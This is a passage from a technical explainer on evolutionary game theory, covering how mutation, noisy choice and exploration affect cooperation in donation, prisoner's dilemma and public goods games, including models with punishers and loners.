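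A long-run average may also describe the population only over a very long time. At μ = 0.0001 and N = 20, a new cooperator appears among defectors every 20,000 updates on average, and cooperation then spreads to the whole population 1.3% of the time. The population therefore stays all-defect for about 1.5 million updates, or 74,000 per individual, and then all-cooperate for about 8,200 per individual. If everyone reconsidered their strategy once a week, one full cycle would last about 1,600 years. Each takeover lasts fewer than 40 updates per individual on average.

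Unequal mutation rates matter more here than in a large population. If defectors become cooperators at the rate u and cooperators become defectors at the rate v, the ratio of time spent in full cooperation to time spent in full defection is (u/v)·ρ_C/ρ_D. Dividing u by ten or multiplying v by ten each reduces the share of cooperation from 10% to 1.1%. In the infinite population v had hardly any effect, but here an all-cooperating population lasts until a defector appears, and v determines how long that takes. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, give an example with three strategies and ten players. One strategy occupied 6% of the time when all mutation rates were equal, and 87% when its players mutated a hundred times less often than the others.

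### More frequent mutation: a few cooperators most of the time

When mutation is more frequent, new mutants appear before the previous ones have gone, and the small minority of the infinite population returns. Subtracting T⁻ from T⁺ gives the average change in the number of cooperators per update. With x = j/N, it is

−(1 − μ)·tanh(βD/2)·x(1 − x) + (μ/2)(1 − 2x).

This is the replicator-mutator equation for the donation game, with c replaced by (1 − μ)·tanh(βD/2). For large N, D is close to c, so the formula for x* applies with c replaced by (1 − μ)·tanh(βc/2).

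The table compares this formula with the exact long-run average for two populations, again with b = 3 and c = 1. One has 100 individuals and fairly strong selection, and the other has 20 individuals and weak selection.

| Population | μ | Average share of cooperators | Formula for large N | Share of time both strategies are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100, β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 8% |
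| | 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 57% |
| | 0.1 | 10.5% | 10.6% | nearly 100% |
| N = 20, β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| | 0.01 | 18% | 9% | 41% |
| | 0.1 | 40% | 39% | 98% |

In the population of 100, the formula gives the right average at all three mutation rates. At μ = 0.001 the average is about 0.1 cooperator. The population has no cooperators 92% of the time, and usually only one or two otherwise. At μ = 0.1 there are about 10 cooperators on average, typically varying by about four, and they almost never disappear. The formula works even when cooperators are usually absent because the mutants' lines of descent are short-lived and rarely interact, so the average doesn't depend on whether several lines exist at once or one exists now and then. Takeovers by cooperators are too improbable to affect the average, since in the limit of rare mutation the population would be all cooperators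 only about e^(−102) of the time.

In the population of 20 with weak selection, takeovers matter. At μ = 0.0001, the formula predicts 0.1% cooperators, a hundredth of the true average, because it leaves out the long periods in which everyone cooperates. As μ rises, mixtures of cooperators and defectors replace these periods and the formula becomes accurate. At μ = 0.1, the two averages are 40% and 39%.

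Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) showed in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* that population size alone can move a population from one pattern to the other. They used the Moran process, a standard model from population genetics. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Fitness was 0.8 plus 0.2 times the payoff from a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.25, and 1% of offspring had the other strategy, which corresponds to μ = 0.02. With N = 50, the most common state was all-defect, with a smaller peak at all-cooperate. With N = 10,000, the population stayed near 14% cooperators, the stable point of the replicator-mutator equation for this process. Defectors were fitter than cooperators in every state of both populations.

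Without selection, the calculated threshold in the model is an actual switch rate of 1/(N + 2), or μ = 2/(N + 2), which is about one switch per generation in the whole population. Below this threshold the population is mostly near one of the uniform states, and above it mostly in a mixture. For N = 50 the threshold is μ = 0.038, above the value used in the paper. For N = 10,000 it is 0.0002, far below that value. The same calculation for pairwise comparison gives a threshold of μ = 1/(N + 1).

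### Which strategy is more common

Mutation and selection strength have a large effect on how many cooperators there are, but under pairwise comparison they do not decide whether cooperators or defectors are more common in the long run. Antal and colleagues prove that cooperators have the higher long-run average if and only if

R(N − 2) + S·N > T·N + P(N − 2).

This condition depends only on the payoffs and the population size. It holds for any positive β and any mutation rate between 0 and 1.

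The proof starts from payoffs for which the two sides are equal. Cooperators then have the same advantage when there are j of them as defectors have when there are j defectors. Swapping the names of the two strategies therefore leaves the process unchanged, so T⁺(j) = T⁻(N − j). This makes a state with j cooperators as common as a state with j defectors, and each strategy has an average frequency of one half. Raising R or S increases what cooperators earn, so T⁺ rises and T⁻ falls wherever these payoffs matter, and the average frequency of cooperators rises above one half. Raising T or P has the opposite effect.

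In a prisoner's dilemma the condition can never hold. Rearranged, it reads

(R − P)(N − 2) > (T − S)N.

Since T > R and S < P, T − S is larger than R − P, and N is larger than N − 2, so the right-hand side is always larger. Cooperators therefore average less than half the population in every prisoner's dilemma, at any population size and mutation rate. In the donation game, the right-hand side exceeds the left by 2[(N − 1)c + b], twice the expression in the exponent of the fixation ratio. For the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D is exp[−β(1.5N + 2)], so a population of 20 with β = 0.1 would consist entirely of cooperators 3.9% of the time, compared with 10% in the donation game.

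A shorter argument works for the prisoner's dilemma. Without selection, mutation and copying treat the two strategies alike, so each averages one half. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every composition of the population, so selection makes each increase in cooperators less likely and each decrease more likely, which brings their average below one half. The theorem is more useful in games where the population's composition determines which strategy earns more. Antal and colleagues give the example of a snowdrift game with R = 10, S = 3, T = 11 and P = 1. Cooperators are more common than defectors if the population has at least 19 members, less common if it has at most 17, and equally common at 18. If strategies spread by pairwise comparison, an observer who found a cooperating majority in a small population could conclude that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma with random meetings.

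The theorem requires that payoffs from different opponents add up, and that the process depend on payoffs only through the difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs. The Moran process violates the second requirement because it depends on the ratio of their fitnesses. The condition still holds there when selection is weak, since the ratio then depends only on the payoff difference, but it fails under strong selection. In the snowdrift example with N = 18, if fitness equals payoff and mutation is extremely rare, the ratio of the fixation probabilities is about 3.7 in favour of cooperators, and the population consists entirely of cooperators 79% of the time instead of half. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators stay below one half under the Moran process too, at any selection strength for which fitness remains positive, because defectors are fitter in every state.

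Interactions among more than two players break the first requirement, and *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that in such games the ranking of the strategies can change with the strength of selection. With more than two strategies, the ranking can also depend on the mutation rate, according to Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*. Their formula for weak selection also says how far below one half cooperators fall in the two-strategy donation game. If the game changes fitness by a factor δ per unit of payoff, and δN is much smaller than 1, their average share in a large population is

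1/2 − δcN(1 − μ)/[4(1 + Nμ)].

With N = 100, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, cooperators make up on average 47.5% of the population when mutation is very rare and 49.8% at μ = 0.1. Selection this weak barely favours one strategy over the other, so an observer who sees a nearly even split can infer little about whether cooperation is advantageous.

### When the rare-mutation shortcut is valid

Treating the population as always uniform simplifies calculations because a population of 100 individuals with 25 strategies has more than 10²⁵ possible compositions but only 25 uniform states. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024) uses this shortcut with pairwise comparison for 25 strategies, and for 49 in a larger version of its model. Whether the shortcut is justified depends on the update rule, the game and how small μ is.

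Fudenberg and Imhof proved this for a broad class of imitation processes. The proof requires that, without mutation, a population never leaves a uniform state and always eventually leaves a mixed one. It also requires that the chance of one mutant appearing in a uniform population is proportional to the mutation rate, and that the chance of two appearing at once is much smaller. The chance of moving from one uniform state to another is then the rate at which the relevant mutant appears multiplied by its probability of fixation. If these moves determine a single long-run distribution over the uniform states, the long-run distribution of the full process approaches it as the mutation rate goes to zero. The share of time spent in mixed states shrinks in proportion to the mutation rate, so what happens in them affects the result only through the fixation probabilities.

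McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof that covers some further processes, and *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extended the method to games between separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. The shortcut does not apply when individuals choose the best reply to the current population. Such an individual would defect even if everyone else cooperated, so a population of cooperators would not stay that way even without mutation.

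These theorems hold in the limit as μ goes to zero and do not specify how small μ must be. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measured the shortcut's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate probabilities of all the states, which gives a number between 0 and 1. For every two-strategy game without a stable mixture, including every prisoner's dilemma, the error stays small if μ is well below 1/(N ln N). Earlier work used a stricter rule, that μ should be well below 1/N². In the donation game, their estimate guarantees an error below 5% if μ is below about 0.00018 for N = 20 and 0.000024 for N = 100. (The rates in Wu and colleagues' paper are half of these because they count only mutations that change the strategy.) The shortcut is therefore safe for the population of 20 at μ = 0.0001, in which both strategies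 are present only 0.6% of the time.

In games with a stable mixture of strategies, uniform states dominate only at much lower mutation rates. In a snowdrift game, the population can stay in the mixture for a time that grows exponentially with N, so the mutation rate must be below the order of e^(−N)/√N. For N = 100, with β and the payoffs of order one, that is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so no real population would meet the condition.

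Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a small error by this measure can be large compared with the level of cooperation. In the population of 100 with β = 0.1, the shortcut gives an average of 0.004% cooperators. At μ = 0.00002, which is within the 5% bound, mutants whose lines soon die out continually appear and add about 0.02%, five times as much as the periods in which everyone cooperates. The shortcut correctly predicts that the population is nearly always all-defect, but it underestimates the number of cooperators and misses their main source. The rare takeovers account for most of the cooperation in this population only if μ is about one in a million or less.

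## Individuals who learn from their own payoffs

In the models so far, mutation created cooperators and copying determined how long their strategy lasted. Copying makes less sense when players differ, because an action that suits one may not suit another. Couto et al. (2022), in *Introspection dynamics*, instead use a learning rule based on a player's own payoffs. At each step, one randomly chosen player compares the payoff it just received with what the other action would have earned if everyone else had still acted as they did. It switches with the same probability as in pairwise comparison, 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), except that Δ is now the hypothetical payoff minus the actual one.

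In the donation game, a player always earns c more by defecting than by cooperating. The benefit b doesn't affect this difference, because the player receives the same benefits from others either way. In a small population of copiers, by contrast, b worked against cooperation.

### The formula and its proof

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, add random changes to this rule. At its turn, a player mutates to cooperation with probability μ0 and to defection with probability μ1, whatever it was doing before, and otherwise compares payoffs. In terms of the mutation rate μ used so far, a player who picks at random between the two actions has μ0 = μ1 = μ/2. The long-run probability that a player cooperates is

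p = (1 − μ0 − μ1)/(1 + e^(βc)) + μ0.

To prove this, let q = 1/(1 + e^(βc)) be the probability that a defector who compares payoffs switches to cooperation. A defector whose turn comes ends up cooperating with probability (1 − μ0 − μ1)q + μ0. A cooperator who compares payoffs switches to defection with probability 1 − q, so it ends up defecting with probability (1 − μ0 − μ1)(1 − q) + μ1. It therefore remains a cooperator with probability (1 − μ0 − μ1)q + μ0, the same as for a defector. So a player leaves each turn as a cooperator with the same probability p, whatever it did before and whatever the others are doing.

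A player therefore reaches its long-run level of cooperation at its first turn. If everyone starts as a cooperator, that start affects only the players who have not yet had a turn, who make up about 5% of a large group after an average of three turns each. In the long run, players' actions are also independent of each other. In a group of 20 with p = 5%, nobody cooperates about 36% of the time, and the whole group practically never cooperates at once. Small populations of copiers have long periods of full cooperation, but groups of these learners don't. The size of the group doesn't affect p.

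### Two players with different costs

Couto et al. had already worked out a donation game in which b = 1, β = 5, and cooperating costs one player 0.6 and the other 0.1. Without mutation, the first player (βc = 3) cooperates with probability q = 0.047 and the second (βc = 0.5) with probability q = 0.378. Foster and colleagues add mutation with μ0 = 0.05 and μ1 = 0.15. The formula then gives p = 0.8 × 0.047 + 0.05 = 0.088 for the first player and p = 0.8 × 0.378 + 0.05 = 0.352 for the second.

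Multiplying these probabilities gives the long-run frequency of each outcome. Both players defect 59.1% of the time, only the low-cost player cooperates 32.1% of the time, only the high-cost player cooperates 5.7% of the time, and both cooperate 3.1% of the time.

Mutation raises the first player's cooperation from 4.7% to 8.8% but lowers the second player's from 37.8% to 35.2%. In this example, one mutation in four leads to cooperation, so p is a weighted average of q (weight 0.8) and one quarter (weight 0.2). Mutation therefore moves every player's cooperation towards 25%, which is above the first player's level without mutation and below the second's.

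### Noisy choice and mutation

Cooperation has two sources in the formula. A player with finite β sometimes switches to the action that earns less, and mutation changes actions regardless of payoffs. The table separates the two effects for equal mutation rates. For comparison, its last column gives the cooperation level in a large population of copiers who use pairwise comparison.

| βc | No mutation | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 | Copiers, μ = 0.01 |
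|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.1% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.3% | 15.7% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.50% | 5.0% | 0.50% |

Copiers with a finite β also make mistakes, but without mutation a large population of them still loses all its cooperators. A player who compares the two actions on its own can return to cooperation at any time, so persistent cooperation among such learners is not evidence of mutation. Mutation contributes more to cooperation than noisy choice only when βc exceeds about 5.3 for μ = 0.01, or about 2.9 for μ = 0.1.

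As β grows, q goes to zero and p approaches μ0. Players who respond perfectly to payoffs cooperate only when a mutation makes them do so, and without mutation they always defect. In this limit μ1 no longer matters, because a cooperator would switch to defection at its next turn anyway.

Changing the stakes can distinguish the two sources. Suppose a player cooperates 5% of the time. The player could be a perfect responder with μ = 0.1, or a noisy player who never mutates and has βc = 2.94. If the cost of cooperating doubles, the perfect responder still cooperates 5% of the time, while the noisy player cooperates only about 0.3% of the time.

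A group's average cooperation level can also hide differences between its players. Foster and colleagues give each player its own β and mutation probabilities, then average the players' cooperation levels to get the group's. If nine players out of ten always defect and the tenth ignores payoffs and chooses at random, the average is 5%, the same as when all ten respond perfectly and explore at μ = 0.1. Telling these two groups apart requires a record of who cooperated.

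### How long an accidental cooperator lasts

For copiers, the level of cooperation was roughly the inflow of mutants divided by their selective disadvantage. For perfect responders it is the inflow per turn, μ0, because a learner reconsiders its own mistake at its next turn, whereas a copied mistake can persist.

Among copiers with βc = 0.1, the number of cooperators that trace back to one mutation falls by only 5% per turn, so each mutation leads to about 20 turns of cooperation in total, spread over several individuals. With μ = 0.01, about 9% of the population cooperates, although mutation produces a new cooperator in only 0.5% of turns.

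When players learn from their own payoffs, no one copies a player's accidental cooperation. It lasts until that player's next turn, when the player cooperates again only with the usual probability p. Weak selection does not make these accidents last longer, but it makes them much more frequent because choices are noisier. Under very strong selection the two models agree, since cooperation among copiers also settles close to μ/2 at low mutation rates.

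### The limit of one half

With equal mutation rates the formula becomes

p = q + μ(1/2 − q),

so cooperation changes linearly with the mutation rate. Each increase of 0.01 in μ adds the same amount, at most half a percentage point. As long as defection pays, q is below one half, so mutation raises cooperation but cannot push it past one half. If cooperating paid, q would be above one half and mutation would reduce cooperation.

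Unequal mutation rates remove this limit. With μ0 = 0.4, μ1 = 0.1 and βc = 1, p is 0.5 × 0.269 + 0.4, or 53%. The majority then cooperates because random changes to cooperation are four times as likely as random changes to defection, although every cooperator would earn more by defecting.

*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares learning from one's own payoffs with copying in the public goods game introduced earlier, with d players and a multiplier r. The net cost of contributing, c(1 − r/d), replaces c in the formula for p. If r is larger than d, this cost is negative, and a player earns more by contributing, whatever the others do. Defectors still earn more than contributors in the same group, because everyone receives an equal share of the pot but only contributors bear the cost c. Copiers compare their payoffs with those of other players, whereas introspective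 players compare the payoffs of their own two options.

The paper proves that the limit of one half on cooperation among copiers, already known for the prisoner's dilemma, holds whenever every defector earns more than every cooperator and mutation favours neither action. It also compares copying with introspection in groups of two to eight players, using 28,000 parameter combinations for each. Copying never produced a cooperating majority. Introspection never produced one with r below d, but it did in 90% of the cases with r above d. In the other 10%, β was zero, so players ignored payoffs and cooperated exactly half the time. The two kinds of learning therefore differ most when cooperation is in the individual's own interest, and the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

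### Prisoner's dilemmas the formula does not cover

The proof requires the gain from defecting to be the same whatever the other player does, so T − R = P − S. Every donation game satisfies this, since both differences equal c, but most prisoner's dilemmas don't. With the textbook payoffs the differences are 2 and 1, so a player's chance of cooperating depends on what the other is doing.

For two such players, the average level is still easy to find. Let p_C be the probability that a player leaves its turn as a cooperator when the other cooperates, and p_D the same probability when the other defects. These are the values of the formula with c = T − R and c = P − S. The other player cooperates a fraction x of the time, so x = x·p_C + (1 − x)p_D, and therefore

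x = p_D/(1 + p_D − p_C).

With β = 1 and no mutation, p_C is 11.9%, p_D is 26.9%, and x is 23.4%. The players' actions are no longer independent. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) gives the general solution for two-action games without mutation. Under this solution, both players cooperate in 2.8% of rounds, compared with 5.5% if their actions were independent. Mutual cooperation is rarer because defecting gains most when both players are cooperating.

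With more than two players, an exact solution generally requires tracking every combination of actions, of which there are 1,024 for ten players. The formula still gives bounds: with the textbook payoffs, the average gain from defecting always lies between 1 and 2, so the cooperation level must lie between the formula's values for c = 2 and c = 1. Both bounds approach μ0 as β grows, so in every prisoner's dilemma, perfect responders cooperate only because of mutation.

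### Would noisy learning last?

Couto and colleagues also ask what happens if β is inherited and can evolve. Players learn by introspection, and those with higher average payoffs have more offspring, whose β differs slightly from their parent's. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma that started with β = 0, β kept increasing. In the donation game, a player's average payoff is b times the other's probability of cooperating minus c times its own, so a player who responds more precisely to payoffs gains by cooperating less, without making the other less likely to cooperate. In a snowdrift game, β stopped rising at a finite value, because a player who sometimes deviates at random can push a more precise opponent into cooperating.

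Noisy choice is thus a poor long-term explanation for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if learning rules evolve freely, but the pressure against it weakens as the noise shrinks. At βc = 5, noisy choice lowers a player's payoff by less than 1% of c on average, and a small payoff loss from paying closer attention could outweigh that. The same argument applies to μ0, since a player who rarely explores also loses less payoff by cooperating.

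Some players may not compare actions at all. Under aspiration dynamics, which *The Cooperation Ceiling* also covers, a player becomes more likely to switch actions as its payoff falls further below a target. If everybody defects in a donation game, everybody earns zero. With a target of 1 and β = 1, each player then switches to cooperation with probability 73% at its turn, so new cooperators keep appearing without any mutation. Cooperation stays rare if the target is so low that defectors are satisfied with what a few cooperators provide.

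### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists describe noisy choice with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In its usual form, which *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) sets out, each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), where the expected payoffs are correct given the other players' probabilities. The parameter λ measures precision. At λ = 0 players choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows their choices approach best responses.

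In the donation game, the expected payoff from cooperating is c less than from defecting, so the equilibrium probability of cooperation is 1/(1 + e^(λc)). This is the same formula as for introspection without mutation, with λ in place of β. Mutation is a separate source of cooperation because its rate does not depend on expected payoffs.

The two models differ slightly when the gain from defecting varies. *Disassortative mixing of boundedly-rational players in socio-ecological systems* (2022) gives the equilibrium condition for the textbook payoffs. At λ = 1 it simplifies to p = 1/(1 + e^(1 + p)), so p is about 22.7%, compared with 23.4% for two introspective players. Equilibrium players respond to each other's average behaviour, whereas introspective players respond to the other's last move. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their model predicted human choices better than Nash equilibrium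 did, though *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (2024) notes that the best-fitting λ varied between data sets.

### Exploration in Q-learning

In Q-learning, a computer program keeps an estimate, called the Q-value, of what each action earns and adjusts it as rewards come in. The program must sometimes try actions that currently look worse, in case they have improved. A common rule, Boltzmann selection, chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. As τ approaches zero, the program always takes the action with the highest estimate, and as τ grows without limit, it chooses at random (*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, 2011).

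In 2003 Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts published a selection-mutation model of this process. When learning steps are small, the program's probabilities follow a replicator equation with an extra term for exploration. For two programs with the same starting point playing the donation game, the equation for the probability x of cooperating is, up to a constant that sets the speed,

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x) + τ·x(1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/x).

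The first term is selection, exactly as in a population. The second pushes x towards one half, as mutation does. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ)), the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1/τ. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the equation is exact in this limit for a version of Q-learning that updates the estimates of all actions at once. The equation is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimate of the action just taken.

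Exploration thus takes the place of mutation in the equation, but the level of cooperation depends on c as it does under noisy choice. With c = 1 and τ = 0.2, the program cooperates 0.67% of the time, and doubling c reduces this to 0.005%. In the replicator-mutator equation, doubling c would only halve a small level of cooperation. A program that instead picks an action at random with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated payoff, is closer to mutation in the sense used here. Once it has learned that defecting earns more, it cooperates at the rate μ/2 however large c is.

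## A public goods game with exploration and punishment

In the two-action games discussed so far, exploration has kept a few cooperators in the population without making them successful. When players have more options, exploration keeps every option in use, and some may change the payoffs of cooperators and defectors. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) studied this in the public goods game, a group version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players may pay into a shared pot.

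### The model and the exploration floor

Random groups of five players from a population of 100 play the game with c = 1 and a multiplier of 3. Contributing therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4, and a defector's advantage in a population this small is slightly larger, at 0.42.

Players copy each other by an extreme form of pairwise comparison. A player copies the other whenever the other's payoff is higher, however slightly, and the outcome is random only when their payoffs are equal. As before, a player explores with probability μ instead of comparing payoffs.

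With only cooperators and defectors, every comparison favours the defector, so the multiplier and the cost do not affect the outcome as long as defecting gives the higher payoff. The formula for x* from the large well-mixed population applies with c replaced by 1 − μ, which gives 0.5% cooperators at μ = 0.01, 5.2% at μ = 0.1, 11% at μ = 0.2 and 29% at μ = 0.5. Defectors outnumber cooperators at every μ below 1.

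These figures are close to μ/2, the lower limit already seen for pairwise comparison in a large population. With d strategies (d now counts strategies, not players), exploration keeps the average share of each at or above μ/d, whatever the payoffs. At any moment, a fraction μ of the players chose at random at their last turn, and 1/d of them chose any given strategy, so its share is at least μ/d even if everyone who compares payoffs abandons it. These figures are a little higher than μ/2 because a cooperator who compares payoffs with another cooperator remains a cooperator.

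Traulsen and colleagues consider exploration rates above 10%, far higher than genetic mutation rates, because about 20% of people contribute in compulsory public goods games without punishment. They cite this figure as a personal communication from the biologist Manfred Milinski. People also act on emotion or try to outguess each other, and the model counts all of this as exploration. The two-strategy game produces 20% cooperators when the exploration rate μ is about 0.35. But this argument assumes that exploration explains the 20%. People who contribute because they care about others would produce the same figure, so an independent estimate of μ requires observing how individual players switch strategies, as later experiments did.

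### Why a few punishers are enough

The next version of the game adds punishers. A punisher contributes like a cooperator, then pays 0.3 for each defector in its group to reduce that defector's payoff by 1. Cooperators benefit from the punishment without paying for it, so they earn more than punishers when there are defectors to punish and the same when there are none.

A defector shares its group with 4 of the 99 other players, so each punisher in the population lowers its payoff by 4/99, or about 0.04, on average. Defecting raises its payoff by 0.42 before punishment, so cooperators earn more than defectors when at least 11 of the 100 players are punishers.

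Without exploration, defectors still win in the end. Punishers can keep out defectors but not cooperators, who earn just as much as punishers while nobody defects. Cooperators can therefore replace the punishers by chance copying, which leaves nobody to fine the next defector.

Traulsen and colleagues find that the stable states change as exploration becomes more common. When μ is close to zero, the only stable state is near all-defect. Around μ = 0.2 there are two, one near all-defect and one in which cooperators dominate, and chance can move the population from one to the other. At μ = 0.5 the only stable state is closest to all-cooperate.

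This change occurs because, with three strategies, at least μ/3 of the players are punishers on average, however low their payoffs. At μ = 0.5 this minimum is 17%, well above the 11 players needed, so defectors always earn less than cooperators. At μ = 0.1 it is only 3%, and the fines barely reduce defectors' payoffs. The values in the table come from applying the copying rule to the average payoffs in a very large population.

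| μ | Cooperators in the game without punishers | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 8% | 7% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 58% | 24% | 18% |

The last three columns are for the game with punishers. In this calculation, the cooperative state replaces the defecting one just below μ = 0.3, and there is no range in which both are stable. The middle regime that Traulsen and colleagues place around μ = 0.2 is therefore less certain than the regimes at low and high μ. In a population of 100, the number of punishers at μ = 0.2 averages about seven but fluctuates by two or three, so it sometimes passes the threshold by chance.

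Cooperators gain most from this arrangement. At μ = 0.5 punishers are only slightly more common than defectors, because they keep paying to fine the defectors that exploration creates. Traulsen and colleagues note that this agrees with experiments in which punishers do not end up better off.

Part of the rise in contributions comes from which strategies the model includes. Punishers also contribute, so two of the three strategies involve contributing, and a population choosing entirely at random would have 67% contributors. Exploration alone guarantees a share of at least 2μ/3, or 33% at μ = 0.5. The actual share is 82%, above the 67% from random choice, so the fines matter too.

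### Staying out of the game

When exploration is rare, the option to stay out of the public goods game helps cooperation. In *Via Freedom to Coercion*, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) give players who stay out a fixed income of 1, compared with 0 for each player in a group of defectors and 2 for each player in a group of cooperators. They call players who stay out nonparticipants, and later papers call them loners. Anyone who is the only participant in a group also receives the fixed income.

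Without punishers, the option to stay out makes the strategies replace one another in a cycle. If most players defect, staying out earns more. If most stay out, the few who join play in small groups, where contributors get back a large part of their own contributions, so cooperators do well. Once cooperators are common, groups are large again and defectors spread.

With the copying rule described above, the rare-mutation shortcut gives the share of time the population spends in each uniform state. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it earns the same as they do. Half of the time, chance copying produces a second cooperator, after which cooperators earn more and take over. A mutant defector always takes over from cooperators, and a mutant loner always takes over from defectors. The loner state therefore lasts twice as long as the others, and the population spends 50%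 of its time as loners, 25% as cooperators and 25% as defectors.

Adding punishers changes these shares. A loner population is now equally likely to be replaced by cooperators or punishers. Defectors soon replace cooperators, but only cooperators can replace punishers. They do so by chance copying, which takes M attempts on average in a population of M players. The population therefore spends a share (M + 2)/(M + 8) of the time as all punishers and 2/(M + 8) in each of the other three states. For M = 100, that is 94% and about 2% each. Loners are rarely present, but they are the only way out of all-defect, because neither a single cooperator nor a single punisher can spread among defectors.

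In the 2007 paper, strategies spread by a Moran process with weaker selection, and the population consisted of punishers 72% of the time, cooperators 14%, loners 9% and defectors 5%. When participation was compulsory, it consisted of defectors almost all the time. When punishers also fined loners, the punishers' share fell to 40%, because they then replaced loners less easily.

Traulsen and colleagues found that at high exploration rates, cooperators dominate whether or not players can stay out of the game, because exploration already produces the punishers.

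The result for rare exploration also depends on players switching equally often between all strategies. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, made random switches out of the loner state rarer than the others. Risk-averse players might behave this way, as might animals that need several genetic changes before they can live in groups. If loners join the game at a hundredth of the normal rate, then by the calculation above a population of 100 consists of loners 65% of the time and punishers 33% of the time. Larger populations can have rarer switches and still reach the same result, because their punishers last longer once established.

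### When explorers also punish cooperators

In the compulsory game, exploration helps because the punishers it creates fine only defectors. In experiments, some defectors also pay to punish cooperators. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand added this possibility to the same game, with the same group size, multiplier, fine and cost. Each player decides whether to contribute, whether to punish cooperators and whether to punish defectors, which makes eight strategies. They used a Moran process instead of copying.

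When exploration is common enough, all strategies are nearly equally frequent. In the game with cooperators, defectors and punishers of defectors, a third of the population then punishes, and a defector loses about 1.35 in fines, more than three times the 0.42 it saves by not contributing. With all eight strategies, half of the population punishes defectors and half punishes cooperators. Cooperators and defectors each lose about 2.0 in fines, so defectors keep their advantage of 0.42. Hauser and colleagues prove that the average disadvantage of cooperating in this limit is the same as in the game without punishment.

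Their simulations show the same pattern over a wide range of lower exploration rates, with punishment raising cooperation above one half only if nobody could punish cooperators. The pattern also held when they varied the strength of selection a hundredfold at a fixed, fairly high exploration rate. The difference between the two games therefore comes from the available strategies and does not depend on a particular strength of selection.

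In the voluntary game, the effects of punishment again cancel out when all types of punishment are allowed. If loners can neither punish nor be punished, frequent exploration makes punishment harmful to cooperation, because loners avoid the fines that all other players face. In earlier work, the same exemption helped cooperators at very low exploration rates.

Hauser and colleagues have a strong case against treating the 2009 result as a general effect of exploration, but they do not show that real punishment is evenly divided. Their model assumes that exploration picks each form of punishment equally often. If people who ignore payoffs fine defectors much more often than cooperators, fines would still fall mainly on defectors. With half of the population punishing defectors, as in the arithmetic above, defectors would do worse than cooperators if at most 39% punished cooperators.

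More mutation does not necessarily help cooperation, even where punishment works. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010) studies another well-mixed population, in which cooperation evolves once the multiplier is large enough. Punishment lowers the multiplier needed, but higher mutation rates hinder cooperation. Mutation can help by supplying punishers only if selection would otherwise remove them.

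### Punishers who do not need exploration

Punishers can survive on a grid without random switches. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, placed at least 160,000 players on a square grid, each playing in five overlapping groups with its neighbours. Players could cooperate, defect, or do either while also fining defectors. With a multiplier of 3.5, cooperators who do not punish die out, but cooperators who punish can take over if the fine is large enough, because they form clusters that withstand defectors.

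Exploration at low rates hardly changed these outcomes. Once μ reached about 0.01, defectors took over nearly the whole grid, because random switches put them inside the clusters. In one example, with both the fine and its cost set to 0.6, punishers dominated only up to about μ = 0.001. Near μ = 1 the four strategies were equally common. Cooperation on the grid collapsed at exploration rates much lower than those that rescued it in the well-mixed game.

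Rare exploration greatly sped up the loss of ordinary cooperators. Helbing and colleagues started a grid of 2.56 million players with 60% punishing cooperators, 40% ordinary cooperators and no defectors. Without exploration, the two types earn the same, and their clusters merge extremely slowly through chance copying. With μ at one in a million, two or three players switch at random in each round. Some become defectors, who spread through the ordinary cooperators and are then displaced by the punishers. This removes the ordinary cooperators much faster than chance copying could.

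### Exploration that fades

People in a new situation often explore a lot at first and less as they gain experience. In a well-mixed population with two strategies, there is one stable state for each μ, so as μ slowly declines, the share of cooperators follows that state down towards zero. With punishers, cooperators would lead at first and then lose to defectors once μ fell below the threshold. The cooperation that exploration sustains in the 2009 model would thus be temporary among players who explore less over time.

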